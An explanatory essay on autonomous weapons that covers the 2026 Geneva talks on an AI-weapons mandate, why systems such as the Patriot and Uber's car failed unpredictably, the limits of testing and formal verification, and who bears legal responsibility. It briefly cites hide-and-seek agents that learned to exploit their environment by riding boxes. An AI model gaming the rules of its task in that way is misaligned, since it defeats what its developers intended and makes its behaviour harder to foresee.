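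The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda the same day. It should have ended on Friday but ran into Saturday morning. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the changes to the mandate:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
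| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2 am | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 am | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International and clearly favours a treaty. The decisive meetings were closed, so he relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, including a report that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. JURIST's account matches his on the main points. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, while Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law was enough.

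"Negotiate" would have been a stronger commitment than "elaborate", but Russia or the United States could have blocked a treaty under either version, because both contained "by consensus". The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more in practice. Those words would have committed the group to writing rules that forbid something, which the final mandate does not do.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write its instrument. It will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the member states will again have to decide by consensus.

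## What could have been predicted, and by whom

Under the draft rules from Geneva, states should ensure that the people who use an autonomous weapon can anticipate its effects. Whether that is realistic depends partly on why earlier systems surprised people. Some failures are unknowable, because nobody could have predicted them with the methods and time available. Others are unknown, meaning that somebody could have predicted them but nobody did. Sometimes a person or office knows about a weakness, but the information never reaches the people who need it.

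| Incident | Layers that interacted | Unexpected condition | Who had a warning | Test that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Clock conversion and range gate | More than 20 hours of continuous running | The Patriot Project Office, from Israeli data | A simulated Scud attack after a day of running |
| Tornado, 2003 | Classification, IFF and rules of engagement | A friendly aircraft descending with a dead IFF | Army testers, who had seen the software misclassify objects | Friendly flights towards a battery with IFF switched off |
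| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic mode, launcher status and the missile's seeker | A false track at the moment a launcher became ready | Hawley, about automatic mode in general | A rehearsal of the order with a false track on the screen |
| Uber car at Tempe, 2018 | Classification, path prediction and emergency braking | A person crossing away from a marked crossing, under changing labels | Uber's test drivers | A dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course |
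| Hide-and-seek, 2019 | Movement rules and learned behaviour | An agent grabbing the box it stood on | Nobody | None short of the training itself |
| Drone at Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Not established, possibly navigation and target recognition | A building in the way | Not known | Flights past tall obstacles, if the software was at fault |

### Knowledge in separate places

Hide-and-seek is the only one of these cases that was nearly impossible to predict. The failures at Dhahran and Tempe and the two shootdowns of 2003 could all have been predicted, and in each case someone already had part of the information needed to predict it.

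Before the failure at Dhahran, two groups each had half the information needed to predict it. The Patriot Project Office knew that the range gate drifted, but assumed that crews seldom ran their computers for as long as eight hours. Alpha Battery's crew was in a position to know how long its computer had been on, but the office had not told Patriot users in its warning how long was too long. The Army also had a simulation facility at Huntsville, where GAO staff later practised intercepting Scuds. If the simulator ran the same clock code as a real battery, leaving it on for a day before a simulated attack would have exposed the fault.

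The Tornado case was similar. The people who set the Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles knew which flight profiles would match those criteria, and the air planners knew how aircraft would descend into Ali Al Salem. FlightGlobal quotes a senior RAF source as saying that the Patriot's targeting was "so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria". Anyone with both the criteria and a few days of recorded flights could have checked for such matches before the battery fired.

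The IFF failure would have been even easier to detect. Ground crews tested only Mode 4, and only before take-off. According to the Ministry of Defence, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended after the accident that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a controller once airborne. He also wanted the Tornado modified so that any kind of IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning.

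If Uber had let its software drive in the closed-course exercise it used to train drivers, it would probably have found that the software could not predict the path of someone crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Nobody outside Russia knows what the developers tested or learned from the flights since May, so what could have been predicted about Zaporizhzhia is still an open question.

Hindsight makes these failures look easier to predict than they were. After an accident, investigators know what kind of warning to look for, so they don't have to pick it out from all the others an office receives. GAO counted six modifications to the Patriot's software during the Gulf conflict, so the clock was one problem among several. Any set of well-documented accidents will also contain too few unknowable failures, because a failure that nobody can explain rarely gets a clear published account.

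### Two meanings of predictable

Arguments about the predictability of weapons often go wrong because people use "predictable" to mean different things. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes two meanings. Technical predictability is how consistent a system's performance is with its tests or earlier use. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the system's individual actions in the field.

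The Patriot system of 2003 was more technically predictable than its reputation suggests, since it misclassified objects in the war as it had in earlier tests. It lacked operational predictability because the crews had no idea when to expect an error. A drone swarm may be the reverse, with a steady success rate over many missions even though nobody can say which drone will go where.

Any autonomous weapon has some operational unpredictability, even when it works perfectly, because armies want such weapons for situations in which nobody can specify each action in advance. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the extent to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether or not the outcome is correct. If a commander cannot predict which of three enemy tanks a drone will attack, that does not necessarily create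 a legal problem.

Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, add that predictability depends on the environment and on how well users understand the system, so it can't be measured in the same way everywhere. A test result therefore applies only to the conditions of the test. The Patriot's computer, for example, was predictable enough for a few hours in one place in Europe but useless against Scuds after a day in Saudi Arabia.

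Learned rules widen the gap between developers and users. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) compares two uses of a program that identifies objects by rules nobody can read. If the program only advises a person, nothing happens until that person acts. If developers build it into an autonomous weapon, it may, according to the paper, cause mistaken engagements that are unforeseen and potentially unforeseeable. The comparison holds only if the person has information the program lacks, and the crew that fired at the Tornado had very little.

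### What logic rules out

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a particular behavioural property. His theorem applies to any property that depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No safety tool can therefore read every weapon's code and always report correctly whether the weapon could ever fire at a friendly aircraft. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cite Rice's work among the formal limits on predicting artificial systems.

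The proof is short given Turing's earlier result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

1. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program will ever order fire.
2. Take any program P that has no access to the weapon, and write a new program that runs P and, when P finishes, orders fire.
3. The new program orders fire exactly when P finishes.
4. The tool's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether P finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

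This theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program. It does not prove that nobody can verify a weapon's software, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. Engineers need an answer about one particular program, and they can write that program so that the answer is easy to find. For example, a program with no command to fire will never fire. A verification tool may also return "don't know" for hard cases, and engineers can then rewrite the code until the tool gives a definite answer.

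The theorem also does not strictly apply to a real computer, because it assumes unlimited memory. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of states. Without outside input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. If it does receive input, one can still list every combination of state and possible input, and work out which state comes next. In principle, then, someone could settle every question about what a given weapon's computer might do.

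In practice the list is too long, because each bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. Thirteen registers like the Patriot's hold 312 bits, which can be in about 8 × 10⁹³ states, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms usually estimated to be in the observable universe.

### Counting the combinations

Engineers rarely care about every bit, so they group states into conditions such as "radar missed one object" or "no IFF reply". The invented air-defence weapon has five layers, and 20 conditions in each layer give 3.2 million combinations. A simulator that runs a thousand tests a second can test them all in 53 minutes.

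But that covers only a single moment, and the invented weapon fired because of what happened over two successive radar sweeps. Two moments allow 3.2 million times 3.2 million combinations, or about 10 trillion, which would take the same simulator 325 years to test. Three moments would take about a billion years. Many of these sequences are impossible because aircraft don't jump across the sky, and leaving them out saves a great deal of time. Even so, the fault at Dhahran built up over 3.6 million clock ticks, which is too long for any method that tries sequences one by one.

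Testers therefore sample, often by making sure that every pair of conditions from different layers occurs together at least once. The five layers have 4,000 such pairs. Each test sets one condition in every layer, which covers ten pairs, so 400 well-chosen tests can cover them all. This is an efficient way to find failures caused by two parts clashing, such as the Patriot's mismatched clock conversions. It is less effective when three conditions have to coincide, because the 400 tests include only one in twenty of the possible triples. The Tornado's loss involved three conditions, namely a descent that fitted the criteria, an IFF that did not reply and a battery without a data link.

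Spazian and colleagues also found, without calculations, that testing cannot necessarily cover every problem a complex system might encounter in a complex environment, and that hidden interactions within or between systems can produce emergent effects. They think such effects may be more likely in systems that rely on machine learning.

### What a clean record can show

If testers cannot try every case, they can try many and see how often the system fails. If it fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After seeing *n* trials without a failure, a statistician works out how large *p* could be before that result became implausible, which usually means a chance below 5 percent.

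If a system's failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. So after 100 trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. After 1,000, the limit is about 0.3 percent.

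Two Patriot shootdowns in about 41,000 coalition sorties is a rate of one in 20,500. Showing that an improved Patriot does better requires 3/*n* to be below 1/20,500, where *n* is the number of sorties flown without a shootdown. That takes about 61,500 sorties, one and a half times as many as in the whole campaign. At 100 test flights a day, it would take 20 months, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 97,000 flights.

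This estimate is rough, and its weakest assumption is that every sortie was a trial, since most aircraft never came within reach of a Patriot battery. If only one in ten did, the rate for those flights was one in 2,050, and 6,150 clean flights past a working battery would be enough to show a lower rate. Counting each radar observation of an aircraft as a trial instead raises the number needed. The Defense Science Board put the possible observations in the millions. With two million, the rate would be one in a million, and showing a lower one would take three million clean observations. Those would hardly be independent, however, since a radar that has just classified an aircraft correctly will probably do so again a second later.

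Sources disagree even on the number of batteries. The board counted up to 40 American and 22 coalition fire units, whereas the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* gives 41 and 13. Two shootdowns are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. Treated as a random sample, they are compatible with rates from about one in 5,700 sorties to one in 170,000.

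A long record of successful tests is also no evidence against a failure if the tests leave out the condition that causes it. If the Army had run a million one-hour tests of the Patriot before the Gulf War, the drift in the range gate would not have caused a failure in any of them. The rule of three would have put the failure rate below three in a million, and the battery would still have missed every Scud after 20 hours of continuous operation. Strictly speaking, the count of tests also starts again whenever programmers change the software.

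Testers need far fewer flights to find a rare error if they know which condition to create. Suppose, with invented figures, that one aircraft in 1,000 has a dead IFF and that a battery mislabels one in 20 of those. The error then occurs on one ordinary flight in 20,000, and testers would need about 60,000 flights for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If they switch the IFF off on purpose, they need only 59. But they can do this only if somebody has thought of a dead IFF, so even a few reports from drivers, crews and test engineers are valuable.

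### One battery at a time

The Pentagon's tests of the Patriot differed greatly from both approaches. Its test office described them in *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, a review of the programme's work in 2004. During the main operational test of the PAC-3 version, the testers had one flight mission simulator, a device that feeds artificial targets to real Patriot equipment, so they could test only one battery at a time.

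A battalion usually has six batteries under a common headquarters. The fatal order in the F/A-18 case came from the battalion level, and a test of a single battery is unlikely to include such an order. The test office asked for one or two more simulators and for trials during joint exercises with many types of aircraft. It also noted, more than a year after the war, that it still did not have enough data to fully evaluate the Patriot's wartime performance.

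A year later the office repeated both requests. In *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)* it wrote that the simulators should present realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". Remarkably, the office still had to ask for this two and a half years after the shootdowns. FlightGlobal reports that the battery that fired at the Tornado had been monitoring up to 50 tracks, so a test with a few missiles and no other aircraft would not have closely matched conditions that night.

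There were too few live firings to show how often rare errors would occur. The Army planned 28 flight tests of Patriot upgrades between 2005 and 2010. Even if all of them had succeeded, the failure rate could still have been as high as 10 percent, and the tests measured whether missiles hit their targets, not whether the system avoided firing on friendly forces. The tests did reveal some unexpected behaviour. In November 2005 a battery fired two missiles at a target, received a false signal that a launch had failed, and fired a third, and all three missed.

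### Proving that code meets its specification

In formal verification, engineers specify exactly what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code does it for every permitted input. The proof covers all these inputs together, so engineers do not have to test them one by one. A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of such a proof and rejects the proof if it has a gap.

The Patriot's clock is an example. Suppose the specification had required every calculated interval to be correct to within a thousandth of a second. When the program mixes the two conversions, the error is 0.000000095 seconds multiplied by the number of ticks since start-up. This formula covers every possible running time, so nobody has to test them one by one. The error exceeds the limit after about 10,500 ticks, or 17 and a half minutes. An engineer trying to prove that the program met the requirement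 would have failed at that point and found the fault.

She would have found it only if somebody had written down the requirement and specified how long it had to hold. In the Tornado case, the computer applied its criteria for anti-radiation missiles exactly as written. A proof of this would have succeeded but left the crew in the same danger.

A program cannot directly check whether an aircraft is friendly. It has only radar echoes and radio replies, so engineers have to turn the aim "never fire at a friendly aircraft" into a rule about those. For the invented air-defence weapon, they might require two successive speeds above 400 metres a second before any order to fire. This rule would have saved the two aircraft in the example, and one could prove that the code obeys it. But if there were a third aircraft 250 metres ahead of the leader, the radar might pick up only the last aircraft, then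 only the middle one, then only the first. The track would then show 450 metres a second twice in a row, and the weapon would fire even though the proof was still valid.

The correct behaviour of a trained network is harder to specify. Engineers can sometimes prove that a network will not change its label for a given picture if the picture changes slightly. But nobody can write down what a propane tank looks like from every angle, which is partly why engineers use a network.

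In 2025 and 2026 AI models became able to write many machine-checked proofs that used to need a specialist, and to find flaws in old code that people had overlooked for years. This made verification considerably easier. Engineers need not trust the model that wrote a proof, because the proof assistant checks it, and a model can read a million lines of code without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. The Patriot's mismatched clock conversions were visible in the code itself, so a present-day model would have had a good chance of spotting them.

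Such a reader would find much less in the Tornado's case, because nothing in the code was inconsistent. The danger appeared only when the criteria were compared with the flights around a particular air base. A model could still help by proposing requirements that nobody had written, such as one covering a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed. These proposals may be more useful than the proofs. But someone who knows the operation has to describe it to the model and judge its suggestions, and a model that writes both the specification and the proof could omit the same case from both.

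### Simulation and safeguards that watch the program

People can use simulation without specifying the right answer in advance, because they can watch what happens and notice behaviour they did not expect. Simulation is also the only practical way to study behaviour that is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. But a simulated world contains only what somebody put into it. The false missile track in the F/A-18 case probably came from electromagnetic interference, and a simulator that did not model interference would not have produced it.

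Real data can differ from the data used in development in many ways. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) concludes that autonomous systems will be liable to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". This is true of individual failures, but a developer may still know beforehand roughly how often failures occur and in what weather or terrain.

Engineers can also add a monitor, a small separate program that checks the main one while it runs and blocks certain actions. A monitor can be simple enough to prove correct even if the software it checks is not. In the invented weapon, a monitor could have destroyed the interceptor in flight if the target's apparent speed fell below that of any missile, which would have saved both aircraft.

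But a monitor adds another layer, which can itself cause problems. Uber's one-second wait and the standby setting on the Patriot launchers were meant as safeguards. Spazian and colleagues note that redundant safety measures can make a system more complex or encourage its operators to rely on it too much. A monitor that uses the same sensors as the main program will also be affected by their errors.

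### Limits on area, time and payload

Even when nobody can predict what a weapon will do, people may still be able to rule out some outcomes. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a system's hardware and software always limit its possible actions. A drone with one kilogram of explosive cannot destroy a bridge, however badly its software fails. They therefore treat predictability as one risk factor among several, along with the payload, the time in the air and the number of people within reach. On this view, a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if the harm it could do were negligible.

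The risk also grows with the number of flights. Suppose a drone has made 3,000 test flights without attacking a wrong target, so that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. An army that flies it 500 times over a city still accepts up to a 39 percent chance of at least one wrong attack. The software is just as likely to fail during 500 flights over an empty stretch of sea, but there is nobody there to be harmed.

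Armies have been moving away from such limits. Loitering munitions are uncrewed aircraft that circle over an area until they detect a target, then fly into it and explode. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 models and concluded that their growing range and flying time appear to make it less certain where, when and against whom they will use force. Manufacturers say most models still need a person to authorise each strike. The study relied on open sources, which contain little information about how much control that person has in practice.

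They recommend limits on area and duration, a ban on autonomous use in populated places, and a ban on machine learning in the weapons' targeting functions. The ban on machine learning would exclude rules that nobody can read, but it would not have helped in 2003, because the Patriot's criteria were written by hand. The limits on area and duration would reduce the danger from both learned and handwritten rules.

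Such limits are only as reliable as the equipment that enforces them. A boundary works only while the drone can determine its position accurately, which an enemy can prevent by jamming or imitating satellite signals. A timer needs only a clock, and an error like the Patriot's, a third of a second in 100 hours, would be too small to matter.

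## Who can be held responsible

Somebody had a warning before most of these failures, yet hardly anyone was held responsible. One explanation is that the people at fault were anonymous, protected or hard to identify among the many involved. Another is the responsibility gap, the idea that some machines cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. Better investigation and clearer duties would address the first problem, while the second might require new law or a ban.

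### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) made the argument about machines that learn, and Sparrow (2007) made a similar one about weapons in *Killer Robots*. Their combined reasoning is as follows.

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
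2. The programmers of a learning machine cannot predict or control everything it does, because part of its behaviour comes from what it learned after it left them.
3. An officer who sends out a weapon that chooses its own targets does not control that choice either.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because responsible agents can deserve punishment, and nothing done to a machine makes it suffer as punishment requires.
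5. Such weapons will therefore cause some deaths for which nobody can justly answer.
6. An army fights justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes.
7. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Matthias stops at step 5. He thinks modern societies cannot do without learning machines, so people will have to find moral and legal ways to deal with the gap. Sparrow goes on to step 7. His sixth premise rests on respect for the people killed, whose relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons. He accepts that war brings accidents that are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

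Sparrow's test case is an aircraft whose software deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The software makes no targeting error and has reasons for the attack, though not good ones. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to be blamed themselves.

The comparison also suggests that lawmakers could make it a war crime to release an uncontrollable weapon. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), already makes it a war crime to use children under 15 to fight. When the court in 2012 convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting and using such children, it did not have to decide who was to blame for each thing the children did.

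### Handwritten rules and learned rules

Matthias exempts ordinary programs from the argument. If a programmer writes every line, he says, any error is the programmer's, and someone can always find and fix it. The designers of a neural network lose that ability because they cannot read what the network has learned. They lose still more control if the machine keeps learning in use. Sparrow similarly compares existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, whose shells sometimes land in the wrong place. The officer who orders the fire accepts that risk.

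By these standards the Patriot falls outside the gap, because people wrote its rules by hand. A drone with a frozen recognition network is a borderline case, because nobody can read its rules, although its developers can test the same program that the army will launch.

However, Matthias is too confident about ordinary programs. It is hard to say which programmer was responsible for the failure at Dhahran, because the truncated value of one tenth did no harm until other programmers improved only some of the conversions. None of these programmers had the control that the first premise requires, although they could have had it with more time and a complete list of the conversions. A developer who has thoroughly tested a learned classifier may know its weaknesses better than these programmers knew the Patriot's.

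Control therefore depends less on whether a person or a training procedure produced the rules than on what people could have found out and whether they had the time and authority to act on it. Sparrow extends his argument to cases in which a person makes the final decision. He describes fighter pilots who rely on icons that mark objects as friend or foe, and asks whether a pilot is responsible if the icon is wrong. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado was in almost exactly this position, using a computer that had not learned any of its rules.

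### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) examines how machine learning has changed those barriers.

| Barrier | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people contribute that nobody can say whose action caused the harm | Programmers, the Patriot Project Office and commanders all had a part in the failure at Dhahran |
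| Bugs | People regard software errors as unavoidable, so no particular error seems to be anyone's fault | A Navy officer described the cruiser Gettysburg's IFF trouble as a known problem on several ships |
| Blaming the computer | People talk about the machine as if it had made the decision | A newspaper headline from May 1991 read "Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure" |
| Ownership without liability | Companies own and sell software but disclaim responsibility for the harm it does | Defence contractors can ask US courts to dismiss claims arising from combat |

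Nissenbaum relied on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. The cause is hard to establish when many people are involved, and describing failures as bugs makes the fault hard to see. But these barriers can exist without a responsibility gap, because they make it hard to identify the people who are to blame, whereas according to the gap argument no one is to blame.

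Her main example was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that killed and injured patients with massive overdoses in the 1980s. The US Food and Drug Administration afterwards restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas. People wrote the Therac-25's code and could read every line of it, so the barriers arise even without machine learning. Machine learning makes them worse, because the people who collect the training examples also contribute to the system, and a classifier's wrong answer is even easier to dismiss as unavoidable.

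Nissenbaum argues that accountable people step forward to answer for harm they are to blame for. Ramos (2026) gives an example in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Like the Patriot crew, Ramos had relied on information he could not fully check, but everyone knew whose decision it was.

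### Tracing responsibility back to the launch

Many of Sparrow's critics reply that people remain responsible for what a weapon does after it leaves its operators' control. Schieman writes that there is "an obvious sense" in which people who release lethal robots will bear responsibility for what the robots do. Commanders can still decide whether to launch a weapon, even if they cannot control what it does afterwards.

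Sparrow thinks this is unfair to the commander, who may face punishment for a choice the machine made. This is a good objection if the commander had no way of knowing about the risk or no right to refuse the weapon, but it is much weaker otherwise. Sparrow himself accepts that if a manufacturer discloses that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, those who use it anyway take on the responsibility. Matthias thinks an operating manual has the same effect, because it describes how the machine will behave and so transfers control from the maker to the user.

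On this view, a vague warning transfers very little responsibility to the people who receive it. The Patriot Project Office warned crews about "very long run times" without giving a limit, so it kept most of the responsibility it would have transferred to them by specifying one.

A related reply is that, to be responsible for a failure, people need to foresee only its kind, not the particular instance. A builder who leaves bricks loose on a scaffold is to blame if they fall, even without knowing which passer-by they will hit or when. Matthias rejects this reasoning for learning machines. His example is lifts, 97 percent of which run close to their best performance. He argues that such a statistic does not rule out errors and so cannot be used to decide who is responsible.

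A failure rate doesn't identify who is responsible, but people can be held responsible for taking a risk even if they weren't certain of the outcome. Surgeons and airlines accept known risks every day and can be asked to justify them. Similarly, if an army knows that its drones hit the wrong object once in twenty flights, someone has to decide whether that rate is acceptable over a city, and that person can be asked to justify the decision.

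The reply fails only if nobody could have foreseen even the kind of failure, as with the hide-and-seek agents that learned to ride on boxes. If the developers had tested such a system properly, its first failure would be an accident of the sort Sparrow accepts, but if they had hardly tested it, they could be to blame for fielding it, regardless of what it did afterwards.

### Duties assigned in advance

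Armies already divide responsibility among people who do not control everything their subordinates do. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can therefore solve Sparrow's problem. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, proposes naming the accountable people beforehand, conducting audits with undisclosed tests, and setting stricter conditions for riskier uses. Chateigner compared these measures with eight cases from 1988 to 2025 and found that each addressed a kind of failure that had occurred, but none was enough alone.

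Naming someone on a form can also create a convenient person to blame, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone predicts. Avoiding this requires giving the named person the information and authority to stop the weapon's use. The evaluator of the Patriot's operator training had a defined role but could not require any command to correct the problems it found.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz objects to the whole approach. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs in September 2026, she argues that years of scholarship have not bridged the responsibility gap in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. Work on "responsible AI" is mostly about how a system can comply with the law, but a lawful attack may still be wrong. She understands responsibility as a relationship in which one person answers to another, and thinks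 armies should also ask whether their present course is likely to make the future more violent.

Her warning applies well to a procedure completed only to get a weapon approved. It is a weaker reason to turn away from legal duties, because those duties were often missing, as with the Patriot's training. Nobody has told the families in Zaporizhzhia who launched the drone. A duty to explain would serve the relationship Schwarz describes if the explanation reached the people who were harmed.

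### Applying the argument to the incidents

| Incident | Earlier warning | Who could have acted on it | Who has answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Israeli data showed the range gate drifting | The Patriot Project Office, by giving crews a time limit | No named individual |
| Tornado, 2003 | Army tests had shown that the software could misclassify objects | Those who set the criteria, the training and the rules for opening fire | Nobody |
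| F/A-18, 2003 | Hawley's paper on automatic mode, and the loss of the Tornado ten days earlier | Commanders who combined automatic mode with launchers on standby | A board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director |
| Tempe, 2018 | Test drivers often met people crossing away from marked crossings, and supervisors had caught drivers using phones | Uber's managers | The driver, with a criminal conviction; Uber, with a settlement |
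| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Unknown, although the drones had been in testing since May | The operators and their commanders | Nobody |

In the first four cases, some person or office had both a warning and the power to act on it, so the first premise of the gap argument does not excuse everyone. Nissenbaum's barriers offer another explanation for why so few people answered for these failures. The two individuals who faced punishment or a recommendation for it were also closer to the event than the people who had designed the arrangements.

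At Zaporizhzhia the developers may not have foreseen the crash into the wall, but people chose to send explosives to a gas station. This doesn't refute Sparrow, who was mainly concerned with future machines that have reasons of their own, but it means his argument does little to explain the failures so far.

### Intent and knowledge

Most of these incidents were probably not war crimes. The law of war protects civilians and enemies who have surrendered, among others, but a crew that mistakes an ally's aircraft for a missile does not normally break that law. National military law is often better suited to such cases. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot, Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers training in Afghanistan, killing four. The US Air Force found him guilty of dereliction of duty, an offence that does not require intent to harm, and gave him a reprimand and a fine of about $5,700.

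The usual standard for international crimes is much higher. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have interpreted these words as requiring virtual certainty, so knowingly taking a risk is not enough.

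The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, points out that a machine's apparent decision does not count as the missing intention. In most cases the programmer has no such intention either. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that it would usually be unreasonable to punish programmers or manufacturers, who might not have intended or foreseen what the weapon did.

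The standard is especially hard to apply to systems with a known failure rate. Suppose one flight in twenty ends with an attack on a civilian object. Someone who launches a single drone cannot be virtually certain of such an attack, but a commander who orders 100 flights can be, because the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. Courts normally judge attacks one at a time, however, and it is unclear whether they would consider the flights together.

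The Zaporizhzhia strike may be easier to prosecute than this suggests. Article 8 of the statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object. A prosecutor would have to prove that the gas station was civilian and that the people who chose it as a target knew the facts that made it civilian, but not that anyone wanted the drone to hit the wall. The ICC has jurisdiction over crimes committed in Ukraine even though Russia is not a member. The main difficulty would be identifying those people and getting them to The Hague.

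### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Command responsibility looks more promising, because a commander can be guilty without having intended the crime. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor has to show that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly;
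- the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing or about to commit such crimes; and
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for investigation.

A machine cannot be the subordinate under the first condition, because the ICC can try only human beings and a drone cannot have the intent that makes an attack a crime. Human Rights Watch accepts that an autonomous weapon resembles a soldier in some ways, but concludes that its commander would still escape liability in most cases. Article 28 remains useful if the subordinates are people, such as operators who send drones to civilian targets while their commander ignores it.

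The law is therefore more lenient towards a commander when she uses machines than when she uses soldiers. She can be guilty if she should have known that her soldiers were about to murder prisoners and did nothing to stop them. If she should have known that her drones would attack people who had surrendered, a prosecutor still has to treat the launch as her own act and prove intent and knowledge under Article 30. Legislators could close this gap by making it a crime to use an autonomous weapon recklessly, without having to settle whether machines make choices.

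### Precautions, weapons reviews and the state

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions imposes duties that do not depend on criminal intent. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

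If a drone has no radio link, only its software can cancel an attack after launch. Nobody can stop an artillery shell after it is fired, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, whereas a drone may fly for half an hour while people move into the area. The longer the flight, the more the planners have to do beforehand to meet the duty, such as restricting the area or giving the drone a rule for turning away.

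Article 36 requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. Russia is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it conducts legal reviews under its own policy. States seldom publish these reviews, so outsiders can rarely tell whether the reviewers considered a failure that later occurred. Failing to review a weapon or take precautions is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute.

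Such a failure can make the state responsible. State responsibility requires a breach of an international obligation by conduct attributable to the state, and acts of its armed forces in that capacity are automatically attributable. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a conflict is also responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Nobody has to identify the operator or the programmer, so for Zaporizhzhia, evidence that the drone was Russian and that the attack was unlawful would be enough.

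The usual obstacle is the lack of a court that can hear the claim and enforce a judgment. The Council of Europe set up a Register of Damage for Ukraine in 2023 to record claims against Russia, but the register itself does not pay them. Governments sometimes pay without admitting a breach. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

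### The maker's defence and "war torts"

People injured by a faulty car can usually sue its manufacturer without proving that anybody intended harm. Suing the manufacturer of an American weapon is much harder. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

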